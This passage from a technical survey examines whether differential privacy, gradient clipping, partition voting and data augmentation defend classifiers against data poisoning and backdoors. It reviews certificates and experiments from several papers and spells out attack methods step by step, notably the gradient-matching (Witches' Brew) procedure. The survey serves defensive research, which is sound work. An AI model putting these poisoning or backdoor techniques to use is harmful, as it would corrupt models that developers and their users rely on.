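If an attack would succeed by chance in one of every thousand clean runs and the attacker poisons ten examples, the first term of the bound allows at most 2.7 successes per thousand runs at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. The δ term also grows with ε, reaching about 12,800 times δ at ε = 1, or 0.13 if δ is 0.00001.

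Ma and colleagues used the same reasoning to limit what an attacker can achieve on average. They give each possible model a cost that measures how far it is from what the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to make the cost low. Let J(D) be the average cost over the randomness of training on D. If the cost is never negative and the learner satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then poisoning k examples cannot bring the average below

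J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative cost equals the area under the curve that gives, for each value a, the probability that the cost exceeds a. Changing one example can lower each of those probabilities, and therefore the area, by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k examples one at a time can therefore lower the average cost by a factor of at most e^(kε).

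With ten poisons and ε = 0.1, the cost cannot fall below 37% of its clean value. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.005%, which guarantees almost nothing. To cut the cost tenfold, an attacker must poison at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 the theorem's minimum is only three.

The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD. Ma and colleagues show that the attacker might then reduce the cost to zero with a finite number of poisoned examples. If the clean cost is half the maximum possible cost and δ is 0.00001, their bound no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker controls 86 examples at ε = 0.1, or 12 at ε = 1.

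They also built attacks on private learners. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the learner will draw. The attack chooses k examples to change, then adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the attacker's expected loss. The most effective version began with a trial attack that could change every example, with a penalty for changes, and then selected the k examples it had changed most.

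One test attacked a private logistic regression with ε = 0.1, trained on 317 artificial points, to move the model towards a chosen set of parameters. The attacker's loss, which is lower when the model is closer to that target, was 3.43 with ten changed points and 1.20 when the attacker could change all of them. Ma and colleagues concluded that ten were not enough for a significant reduction. The attacks worked better on real data when the attacker could change more points. One, on a dataset of 310 patients, made the model tend to classify a small group with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Another raised the predicted quality of a poor wine by changing 100 of 1,598 examples, with ε = 1. For the wine attack, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker's loss stays at or above e^(−100) of its value on clean data, so it offered no protection.

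In all these experiments the attacks fell short of what the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the particular learner works, or that their attacks may be too weak. The gap narrowed as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 poisons. Researchers also use the same inequality in privacy audits, where they plant poisons to check whether a program achieves its stated ε.

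### Tracking every model the attacker could produce

A certificate is a guarantee that an attacker who changes at most r training examples cannot alter a particular prediction, and r is called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For the voting certificates below, each addition or deletion is one change, so replacing an example counts as two.

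*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin et al., 2024) computes an interval for each model parameter that contains every value the attacker could produce. Each interval starts as a single point. At every training step, the method finds the lowest and highest values that the update could take under the permitted poisoning, and widens the intervals to account for them. After training, it passes a test input through the network with the intervals in place of single parameter values. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction is certified.

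Clipping matters here because a poisoned example with an unlimited gradient could make an interval infinitely wide after one step. The approach needs no noise and applies to a single model rather than a vote among many. It has the same difficulty that prevents the one-step bounds from simply adding up. Once the parameters are uncertain, the clean gradients are too, and the intervals can grow too wide to certify anything.

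### Deep Partition Aggregation

Another way to get a certificate is to train many models and combine their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this in three steps, without clipping or noise.

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts, using a hash of the example itself.
2. Train one model on each part, with a training procedure that has no randomness.
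3. Predict the class that gets the most votes.

Adding or deleting an example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for "dog" and 20 for "fish", the runner-up. The lead is 50 votes, and each poisoned model can reduce it by at most two, by switching from "dog" to "fish". The prediction therefore stays the same after any 24 additions or deletions.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Certifying an image against 500 additions requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so the MNIST result requires more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 images on average. Handwritten digits are simple enough for the vote to work with so few images per model. The objects in CIFAR-10 are harder to learn, so each model needs more images and the defender has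 to split the training set into fewer parts.

The guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

Later methods get larger radii from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and reuses each example in several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes and improves on both earlier methods.

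Defences may not have much room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples. DPA would come within a constant factor of this limit if its models learned as efficiently as possible. If true, the conjecture also applies to DP-SGD.

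### Certificates for DP-SGD

*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) also uses a vote, but its models differ from one another because of the randomness in DP-SGD.

1. Train many models with DP-SGD, with new noise and new batches each time.
2. Count the models' votes for each class on a test input.
3. From the counts, calculate p₁, a lower limit on the probability that a newly trained model picks the leading class, and p₂, an upper limit for the runner-up. These limits hold with 99.9% confidence.
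4. Find the largest r for which the privacy guarantee keeps the leading class ahead after r changes.

If δ is zero, r changes can lower p₁ to e^(−rε)·p₁ and raise p₂ to e^(rε)·p₂. The leading class stays ahead if r is below ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε). With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, this allows 14 changes at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1.

Liu and colleagues got larger radii with Rényi differential privacy, which tracks the privacy lost over many training steps more precisely. They trained 1,000 small networks for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 networks on 10,000 images each. They compared the results with DPA and with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. The table gives the median and maximum certified radius over the test images.

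| Method | MNIST, median / maximum | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), median / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, Rényi accounting, votes | 127 / 147 | 3 / 13 |
| DP-SGD, Rényi accounting, average scores | 94 / 193 | 3 / 17 |
| DP-SGD, ordinary (ε, δ) accounting, votes | 35 / 44 | 0 / 2 |
| Bagging | 80 / 80 | 4 / 8 |
| DPA | 118 / 125 | 4 / 7 |

On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD doubled the maximum radius but had a slightly lower median than DPA or bagging. On Fashion-MNIST, its certified accuracy at a radius of 80 was 52.21%, compared with at most 27.23% for the other methods.

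The comparison with DPA depends on the set-up. When Liu and colleagues reran DPA with their own choice of networks, its median radius on MNIST was 118, far below the median of more than 500 that Levine and Feizi had reported. The maximum radius in the rerun was 125, which is what a unanimous vote of about 250 models would give, so the rerun probably used far fewer parts than the original. In their own experiments, Levine and Feizi certified more changes for a typical test image on both datasets than Liu and colleagues did with DP-SGD. But the two studies used different networks and may have given up different amounts of clean accuracy.

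### An error in the accounting and a tighter certificate

The Rényi results in the table also depend on a proof in which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies a mistake. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one of r changed examples enters a batch, 1 − (1 − γ)^r, and then assume that the changed examples together can alter the gradient sum by at most C. That limit holds for one example, but r examples in the same batch can alter the sum by rC.

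For MNIST with batches of 128, γ is about 0.0021. If the attacker changes 100 examples, 81% of batches contain none of them, 17% contain one, and 2% contain two or more. The original proof underestimates the effect of that last 2%, so the published Rényi radii are unproven. The 2026 paper first repairs the proof by dividing the noise multiplier by r. This is valid but very conservative, because it assumes that every affected batch contains all 100 changed examples. The repaired proof can only certify radii smaller than the published ones.

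The paper then derives a better certificate that gives each possible number of changed examples in a batch its actual probability. It uses the privacy profile of DP-SGD, a curve δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, rather than a single pair of values. A prediction is certified if

max over ε of e^(−ε)·(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability to which the attacker can push the leading class. The second is the lowest probability, under the same attack, that a model does not choose the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the leading class still leads. The defender checks this for every split of the r changes into additions and deletions. The paper proves that no better certificate is possible from the learner's privacy guarantee alone.

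The experiments started with a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. Training ran for eight passes through MNIST or CIFAR-10, with σ = 3, C = 1 and batches of 128. The new certificate gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier accounting. Longer training reduced the certified accuracy, as expected from the signal-to-noise ratio. The guarantee does not cover poisons in ImageNet, because those would already have affected the starting weights.

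The paper presents its certified accuracies as curves, but a rough calculation gives their scale. It observes that at these settings the noise acts almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. In that case the signal-to-noise ratio derived above also determines the certificate. When only two classes receive votes, the prediction is safe as long as

r · γ√T / σ < z(p₁)

where z(p₁) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the probability p₁ (for example, 1.28 for 0.9). Suppose the defender trains 1,000 models and all of them agree. At 99.9% confidence this supports a p₁ of about 0.993, for which z is 2.46. The largest certified radius is then about 51 on CIFAR-10 and 56 on MNIST. If p₁ is 0.9, the radii fall to about 26 and 29.

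A unanimous vote of 100 DPA models certifies about 50 changes, so DPA reaches a similar maximum with a tenth as many models. It also needs less training, because each model sees only 1% of the data. In the 2026 experiments, each DPA model trained for at most 400 passes through its own part, so 100 models need at most the equivalent of 400 passes through the whole dataset. Training 1,000 DP-SGD models for eight passes each takes 8,000. These figures describe the best case for both methods and do not show which has the higher certified accuracy at smaller radii, where the accuracy of the individual models matters more.

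The same framework can certify a prediction against an attacker who also changes the test input, as in a backdoor attack, if the defender adds noise to the input as well as to the gradients. In one MNIST experiment, the guarantee covered changes to the test image of length up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1, so a visible patch would be far outside that guarantee.

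### What the certificates mean for a deployed model

All these budgets are small compared with the attacks researchers use in experiments. The clean-label attacks Yang and colleagues studied poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. DPA's guarantee covers nine added images, or 0.018% of that dataset, and the median DP-SGD radius is three images, or 0.006%. On MNIST, DPA's 500 images are 0.8% of the data. A defence may well stop attacks larger than its certified radius, but only experiments can show that.

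Certification also lowers clean accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, more noise increased the certified radius but made the models less accurate on unpoisoned data. They configured bagging to match their own method's clean accuracy, so that comparison is fairer than the one with DPA. The certified share in Levine and Feizi's DPA results implies a clean accuracy of at least 50%, because only correctly classified images count towards it.

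The voting certificates apply only if the defender keeps all the models and makes every prediction by their vote. Researchers have derived related certificates for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. A developer who trains and deploys one DP-SGD model gets the group privacy bound instead. This bound limits the probability that training produces a bad model, but it does not certify any prediction of the resulting model.

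## Experiments with attacks that ignore the defence

Certificates cover only small poison budgets, so measuring how well clipping and noise work against larger attacks requires experiments. In most published tests, the attacker prepares the poisons as if the victim trained without clipping or noise. This favours the defender, because an attacker who accounts for the defence can choose more effective poisons.

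Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100, a set of shopping records covering 100 common products. The task in Purchase-100 is to sort customers into 100 types. They trained on 10,000 of these records and tested on another 10,000. Their models were logistic regression, a network with a hidden layer of 256 units, and a network with two convolutional layers. The largest had only about half a million parameters.

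### Attacks on overall accuracy

For the indiscriminate attacks, Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean FashionMNIST images. They added up to 4,320 poisons, equal to 40% of the clean set. They trained for 40 epochs in batches of 300 with DP-Adam, which clips gradients and adds noise like DP-SGD, but then adapts the step size for each parameter.

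The simpler attack flipped the labels of randomly chosen images. With 40% poison, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4 and no noise. If the clean model scored 90%, the poisoned one would score 87.5% without clipping and 89% with it. Smaller clipping norms (1 and 0.1) did no better. Models trained with clipping and noise lost more accuracy than those trained with clipping alone. However, the researchers tried only noise multipliers of 0.1 and below, because they had ruled out any that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Useful privacy guarantees usually need much more noise.

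The stronger attack, published by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in 2017, chooses poisons that maximise the model's loss. With 40% poison and no defence, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178, about six times the drop from label flipping. Clipping norms between 4 and 8 did not reduce the drop, and a clipping norm of 2 increased it to 0.217. Adding noise made little difference.

Hong and colleagues found that the 4,320 poisons were copies of just three images. One image, labelled "coat", appeared 3,970 times, and two images labelled "dress" made up the other 350. An average batch of 300 therefore contained about 79 copies of the coat image, 7 poisoned dresses and 214 clean images. All 79 copies have the same gradient, so their clipped gradients add up in full, while the gradients of the varied clean images partly cancel out. The model fitted the poisons better than the clean data, with over 90%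 accuracy on the poisons and under 80% on the clean images. This may also explain why a clipping norm of 2 made things worse, because the clean images that the model got wrong had large gradients, and clipping shrank the updates that would have corrected those errors.

Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic. A defender could defeat it by deleting duplicates, which would leave three poisons. But gradient shaping was supposed to work without the defender having to search for poisons, and an attacker could make each copy slightly different.

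Under the Steinhardt attack, a clipping norm of 4 raised the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length from 2.497 to 3.645. If anything, this rise suggests that the poisons had more influence under clipping, and the accuracy drop did not shrink. Hong and colleagues, however, took the higher ratio to mean that the poisons had less influence.

The value for ordinary training probably reflects only the number of poisons. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples add up to roughly zero. If c is the average clean gradient and p the average poisoned one, then

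10,800·c + 4,320·p ≈ 0

so p is 10,800/4,320 = 2.5 times as long as c and points the opposite way. The same holds for any attack that adds 40% poison, which would explain why random label flipping gave almost the same ratio. With clipping, it is the clipped gradients that have to balance, so the ratio of the unclipped ones can settle at another value. Either way, the ratio does not measure how far the poisons moved the model.

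### Attacks with one poisoned example

For the targeted attacks, Hong and colleagues used Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label method, in which a poison looks like one class but has the internal features of a target from another. They trained the model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 epochs on the same data plus one poison, in batches of 100. The attacker knew the model and its parameters. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against 46.58% of the targets on Purchase-100 and 50% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results with DP-SGD.

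| Data and model | Success with clipping only | Relative accuracy drop | Success with clipping and noise | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 9.33% (C = 0.1) | below 0.1 | 8.97% (C = 4, σ = 0.01) | below 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST, one hidden layer | 1.33% (C = 1) | 0.04 | 0% (C = 2, σ = 0.8) | below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21.00% (C = 0.1) | 0.48 | 21.21% (σ = 0.4) | 0.15 |

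The one-step bound helps explain why clipping works so well here. A single poison enters one batch per epoch, or 50 batches in all. With the learning rate of 0.08 used for Purchase-100, its direct contribution to the parameters is at most 50 × 0.08 × C/100 = 0.04C, which is 0.004 at C = 0.1.

The percentages come from small numbers of targets. On Purchase-100, the undefended rate is 34 out of 73, and the two defended rates match 7 out of 75 and 7 out of 78. The fall from 34 successes to 7 is too large to be chance, and the two defended settings work equally well.

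On CIFAR-10, clipping alone caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.48, which would take a classifier from 70% to about 36%. The run with noise lost much less accuracy. This is surprising, because noise normally makes a model worse, but that run probably used a larger clipping norm. The attack still succeeded against about a fifth of the targets in that run.

### Attacks with several poisoned examples

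On Purchase-100, Hong and colleagues then let the attacker add more poisons until the attack worked. Clipping alone hardly reduced the success rate, which stayed above 94% at every clipping norm they tried. Tighter clipping did raise the average number of poisons a successful attack needed, from 1.08 at a clipping norm of 8 to 5.43 at 0.1, while the model lost only about 1% of its accuracy. Clipping norms below 0.1 brought no further benefit. Five or six poisons are still only about 0.05% of the training records, and they succeed because clipped gradients that point the same way add up.

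The increase is also smaller than it looks. In a separate experiment without any defence, the attacker needed 1.79 poisons on average, more than the 1.08 needed at C = 8. Clipping raised the number of poisons needed threefold from the undefended average, compared with fivefold from the C = 8 figure.

Strong noise prevented most or all attacks but made the models much less accurate. In logistic regression with C = 4 and σ = 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average. The relative accuracy drop was 0.748. In the network with a hidden layer, σ = 1 reduced the success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.612.

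According to Hong and colleagues, noise harms the model so much because its size stays the same throughout training while the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest, but did not test, scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch. This scaling would take more computation and give up the privacy guarantee. They argue that an attacker would need to control much of the data to influence that average, but the attacker might not need to influence it. If the clipping norm stays fixed while the noise shrinks, a poison that still has a long gradient late in training will stand out more from the noise.

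### Defending only one stage of training

A developer often starts from a model that someone else has trained and retrains it on new data. Hong and colleagues tested whether it helps to use the defence only in the initial training or only in the retraining. They trained logistic regression on Purchase-100, with C = 4 and σ = 0.01 in the stage that used DP-Adam. The poisons appeared only in the retraining data.

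| First training | Retraining | Success with one poison | Success with several poisons | Poisons needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 34 of 73 | 73 of 73 | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | DP-Adam | 13 of 73 | 45 of 73 | 2.47 |
| DP-Adam | Ordinary | 13 of 78 | 78 of 78 | 3.47 |

Using DP-Adam in either stage cut the success of single poisons by more than half. With several poisons, only retraining with DP-Adam stopped any attacks. The average numbers of poisons in the last column are hard to compare, because the average for retraining with DP-Adam leaves out the 28 attacks that failed, and the remaining targets were probably easier.

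DP-Adam in the first stage helps, which is odd because nothing limits the poison during retraining. Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation using a toy dataset of 1,000 two-dimensional points. The model trained with clipping and noise drew a more complicated boundary between the classes and was more confident near it, so a poison would have to change the parameters more to move a target across. They conclude that a company releasing a model for others to retrain should train it with clipping and noise. The experiment supports this only for a small linear model, and the attacker could overcome the advantage with two or three extra poisons.

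### Gradient matching

The attacks described so far either repeat a few images or copy a target's internal features. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues instead design poisons for their effect on training. Adding the target itself to the training data with the wrong label would produce a gradient that pushes the model towards misclassifying it. Their method, gradient matching, produces nearly the same push using correctly labelled images.

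Let a be the gradient of the loss on the target when it carries the attacker's chosen label, and let s be the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker minimises

1 − (a · s) / (‖a‖ ‖s‖)

which is one minus the cosine similarity between a and s. The attack runs as follows.

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and compute a.
2. Choose some training images from the class that the target should end up in, and add small random changes to their pixels.
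3. Randomly shift, crop and flip the changed images, as the victim's training program would, and compute s.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring s closer to the direction of a, keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. A common limit is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds. Then start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the best set of images.

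The alignment matters because of what happens in one training step. Suppose the victim's full training gradient is g, at an angle φ to a, and the gradient of the attacker's loss changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step with learning rate η then changes the attacker's loss by at most

−η ‖g‖ ‖a‖ cos φ + (L/2) η² ‖g‖²

When φ is below 90 degrees and η is small enough, the first term outweighs the second and the attacker's loss falls. Geiping and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a and g stayed positive throughout training in the poisoned model, whereas ordinary training on clean data worked against the attacker's goal.

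The objective depends on the direction of s but not on its length. When Geiping and colleagues matched the length as well, the attack's success rate fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Clipping is poorly suited to stopping this attack because it leaves the direction of each gradient unchanged. Per-example clipping can still change the direction of the sum slightly if some poisoned gradients are much longer than others, and it limits the poisons' effect on each training step.

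On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, it succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8.

Geiping and colleagues also tested a defence that they describe as differential privacy. Adding enough noise to bring the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% reduced accuracy by over 20%. To save computation, they clipped the gradient of the whole batch to a fixed length of 1 and varied only the noise. The experiment therefore tests noise but not the per-example clipping used in DP-SGD. They justified this choice by citing Hong and colleagues for the view that noise is the key factor. That view is consistent with the results for several poisons, but clipping had provided most of the protection against label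 flipping and single poisons.

### Comparison with data augmentation

Data augmentation changes training images at random so that a model learns more general features. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) compared several forms of augmentation with DP-SGD as defences against gradient matching. The experiments again used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of the training images poisoned.

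The simplest method, mixup, averages two images and their labels. A stronger version averages four. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to each image's area, while cutout blacks out a patch. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image, here using cutout, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The table shows the results against an attacker who ignores the defence.

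| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 81.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 86.05% |

DP-SGD with the higher noise level was the most effective at stopping the attack, but it lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Mixing four images was almost as effective and lowered accuracy by less than half as much. With about 20 trials per defence, the difference between attack success rates of 1% and 5% is too small to matter.

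The loss of accuracy is also about half what Geiping and colleagues reported for weaker protection. Their graph includes both an attacker who knows the noise level and one who does not, and the 20% figure may refer to the stronger attacker.

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the study, makes DP-SGD look much worse. It lists attack success rates of 86.25% against DP-SGD and 5% against four-image mixup. This comparison uses only the lower noise level, which had barely worked in 2020 either. The two rates also seem to describe different attackers, since the 86.25% looks like the 2020 result for an attacker who adapts to DP-SGD (86%), while the 5% is for one who does not adapt. The 2020 table gives the fairer comparison.

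The standard ResNet-18 design is also a problem for DP-SGD because it contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale each image's internal features using averages over the batch. One image therefore affects how the network processes the others in the batch, so its influence no longer passes only through its own gradient. A developer has to replace these layers to use DP-SGD properly.

Augmentation also fails in some cases. In the 2021 backdoor tests, the attacker put a small patch on every training image of one class. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, because it often cuts the patch away, but mixup left it at 99.8%. Borgnia and colleagues compared these methods with filters that remove suspicious images, not with DP-SGD.

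### Per-example clipping on larger networks

The later paper *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested DP-SGD against gradient matching, using Opacus, a software library that clips each example's gradient separately. It compared DP-SGD with the paper's own defence, which adds noise to the training images and then removes it with an image-generating model. This also removes most of the attacker's pixel changes. The tests used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with up to 500 poisons and 100 targets per attack. Each table cell gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy.

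| Attack | No defence | DP-SGD | Light denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, trained from scratch | 65% / 92.3% | 4% / 76.0% | 9% / 86.5% |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor, trained from scratch | 35% / 92.4% | 5% / 74.8% | 17% / 86.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, pre-trained network | 100% / 93.5% | 7% / 93.9% | 0% / 93.5% |

DP-SGD reduced the success rate of gradient matching to about chance. A model with 76% accuracy misclassifies 24% of images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign a given target to the attacker's class 2.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues had found much the same when they compared DP-SGD with EPIC. Both results are more encouraging than those for attacks with several poisons on Purchase-100, where stopping the attacker reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. Still, losing 16 percentage points of accuracy would rule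 out DP-SGD for most uses, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin add that it makes training about ten times slower.

The privacy guarantee cannot explain this protection. The models had an ε of 1 but a δ of 0.05, which is 2,500 times the usual limit of one divided by the number of training examples. Group privacy gives no guarantee against 500 poisons at those settings, so the protection must come from the effect of clipping and noise on these particular attacks.

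The attacks appear fragile, since light denoising and four-image mixup also defeat most of them without limiting gradients. Geiping and colleagues saw the same fragility in their own attack. It always succeeded when the victim trained without random crops and flips, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used them. Once the attacker included crops and flips while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%. A low success rate against DP-SGD may therefore mean only that the attacker has not yet accounted for DP-SGD.

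### Pre-trained models and recent work

How much DP-SGD reduces accuracy depends heavily on where training starts. Against Bullseye Polytope, the victim started from a pre-trained network, and DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. The network had already learned useful features, so it had less to learn during the noisy training. This is the most favourable result for DP-SGD in these experiments, and many developers now build image classifiers from pre-trained networks in the same way.

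Pre-training can weaken an attack even without a defence. When Hong, Carlini and Kurakin started from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 65% when they trained from scratch. Sleeper Agent's success rate stayed at 35%. A test of DP-SGD on a pre-trained model therefore needs an undefended run from the same starting point. Otherwise, researchers may credit the defence with protection that came from the pre-training.

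Recent work on private image training does not show how the older results would change. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* trained image classifiers with DP-SGD in 2026, but it reports certified accuracy rather than the success of actual attacks. In text classification, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, found that DP-SGD stopped a backdoor attack that used 67 poisoned examples but not one that used 3,367.

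The results for label flipping and the Steinhardt attack come from logistic regression on two classes of clothing, and those for several feature-copying poisons come from small models trained on shopping records. No later study appears to have repeated them with modern private training. A larger network might do better against the Steinhardt attack, since it could fit three repeated images without losing much accuracy elsewhere, but that flexibility would also make it easier for an attacker to plant a targeted error or a backdoor.

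## Experiments that separate clipping, noise and privacy

When DP-SGD stops an attack, the cause could be the clipping, the noise or the privacy guarantee they give together. This matters to a defender because clipping alone usually reduces accuracy much less than clipping with noise. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argues that privacy itself is no defence and that clipping probably explains the earlier successes. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) found that more noise does weaken backdoors.

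### Vulnerability difference and friendly fire

Oprea and Jagielski judge a defence against ordinary training, using two measures. The first, vulnerability difference, compares the loss on the attacker's target in three models:

V = (defended, poisoned − ordinary, clean) / (ordinary, poisoned − ordinary, clean)

Here "defended, poisoned" is the target's loss in a defended model trained on poisoned data, and the other terms follow the same pattern. V is 0 if the defence brings the loss back to its clean value and 1 if the defence makes no difference. If V is above 1, the target is worse off than without a defence.

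The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence by itself raises the loss on a given example by more than a threshold T. A defender can calculate it for any part of the data, such as a rare class, where average accuracy could hide the damage.

### Privacy without clipping

The attack in these experiments is simple. For each target, the attacker replaces five training examples with copies of the target that carry the wrong label. Oprea and Jagielski tried it on private logistic regression, using a method called objective perturbation. The method draws one random vector b and then finds the parameters w that minimise

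(average loss) + λ‖w‖² + (b · w)/n

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the usual penalty on large parameters. The last term tilts the objective, so its minimum moves in a random direction. As ε grows, b shrinks and the result approaches ordinary logistic regression. Objective perturbation involves no gradient clipping, which makes it a test of privacy noise alone.

One dataset was synthetic, with two features, and the other consisted of the MNIST digits 3 and 5. Ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on both. The table gives medians over the targets, with T = 0.1 for friendly fire.

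| Data | ε | Accuracy | Vulnerability difference | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 31% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 11% |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 3% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 37% |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 28% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 19% |

Stronger privacy made both measures worse. The lower quartile of V was above 1 in every row, so most targets were worse off under private training than under ordinary training.

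But V can be high even when the poison affects both models equally. Suppose poisoning raises the target's loss from 0.05 to 0.10 in an ordinary model and from 0.55 to 0.60 in a private one. The poison adds 0.05 to the loss in both, but V is (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.10 − 0.05) = 11, mostly because noise made the private model less confident. A loss of 0.60 also corresponds to a probability of 55% for the correct class, so with two classes the private model still gets the target right.

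The size of the MNIST dataset probably inflates V further, because five poisons hardly move a model trained on more than 11,000 images, which makes the denominator small. The noise is also stronger on MNIST. The average length of b is at least 2d/ε, where d is the number of parameters. At ε = 0.5, this minimum is 8 for two features but more than 3,000 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the larger n offsets only part of this difference.

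As Oprea and Jagielski point out, these results are compatible with the theorem by Ma and colleagues. The theorem compares a poisoned private model with a clean private model, so it bounds only the harm that the poison adds, not the harm to the target when the defender switches to private training.

For 100 targets, Oprea and Jagielski also measured how much a single poison raised the loss in ordinary training and how often private models classified the same point correctly. The correlation between the two was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST (with the poisoning effect on a log scale). The points that were easiest to poison tended to be the ones that private models most often got wrong, probably because they lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in any direction changes the prediction.

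### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski then ran DP-SGD on the same MNIST digits with the noise multiplier set to zero. Accuracy without clipping was 95.7%.

| C | Accuracy | V, lower quartile | V, median | V, upper quartile | Targets with V below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 | under 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 | 60% |
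| 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 | 50% |

Clipping did much better than objective perturbation, but it beat ordinary training for only about half of the targets. A negative V means that the clipped model, trained on poisoned data, had a lower loss on the target than an ordinary model trained on clean data. Even at C = 0.2, the best setting, V was above 2 for a quarter of the targets. Friendly fire was low, with a median of at most 3% even at the stricter threshold of T = 0.01.

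The tightest clipping gave the worst protection, probably because it slowed training. Each image was scaled to length 1, so the gradient's length in logistic regression equals the prediction error. A limit of 0.05 therefore shortens the gradient of every example on which the model is off by more than 5 percentage points, including the clean examples that would correct the poison's effect.

Scaling the inputs to length 1 also affects the comparison, because it limits every gradient in logistic regression to a length of at most 1. The ordinary model therefore already had some of the protection that clipping provides. Clipping might show a bigger benefit on data with a few very large inputs.

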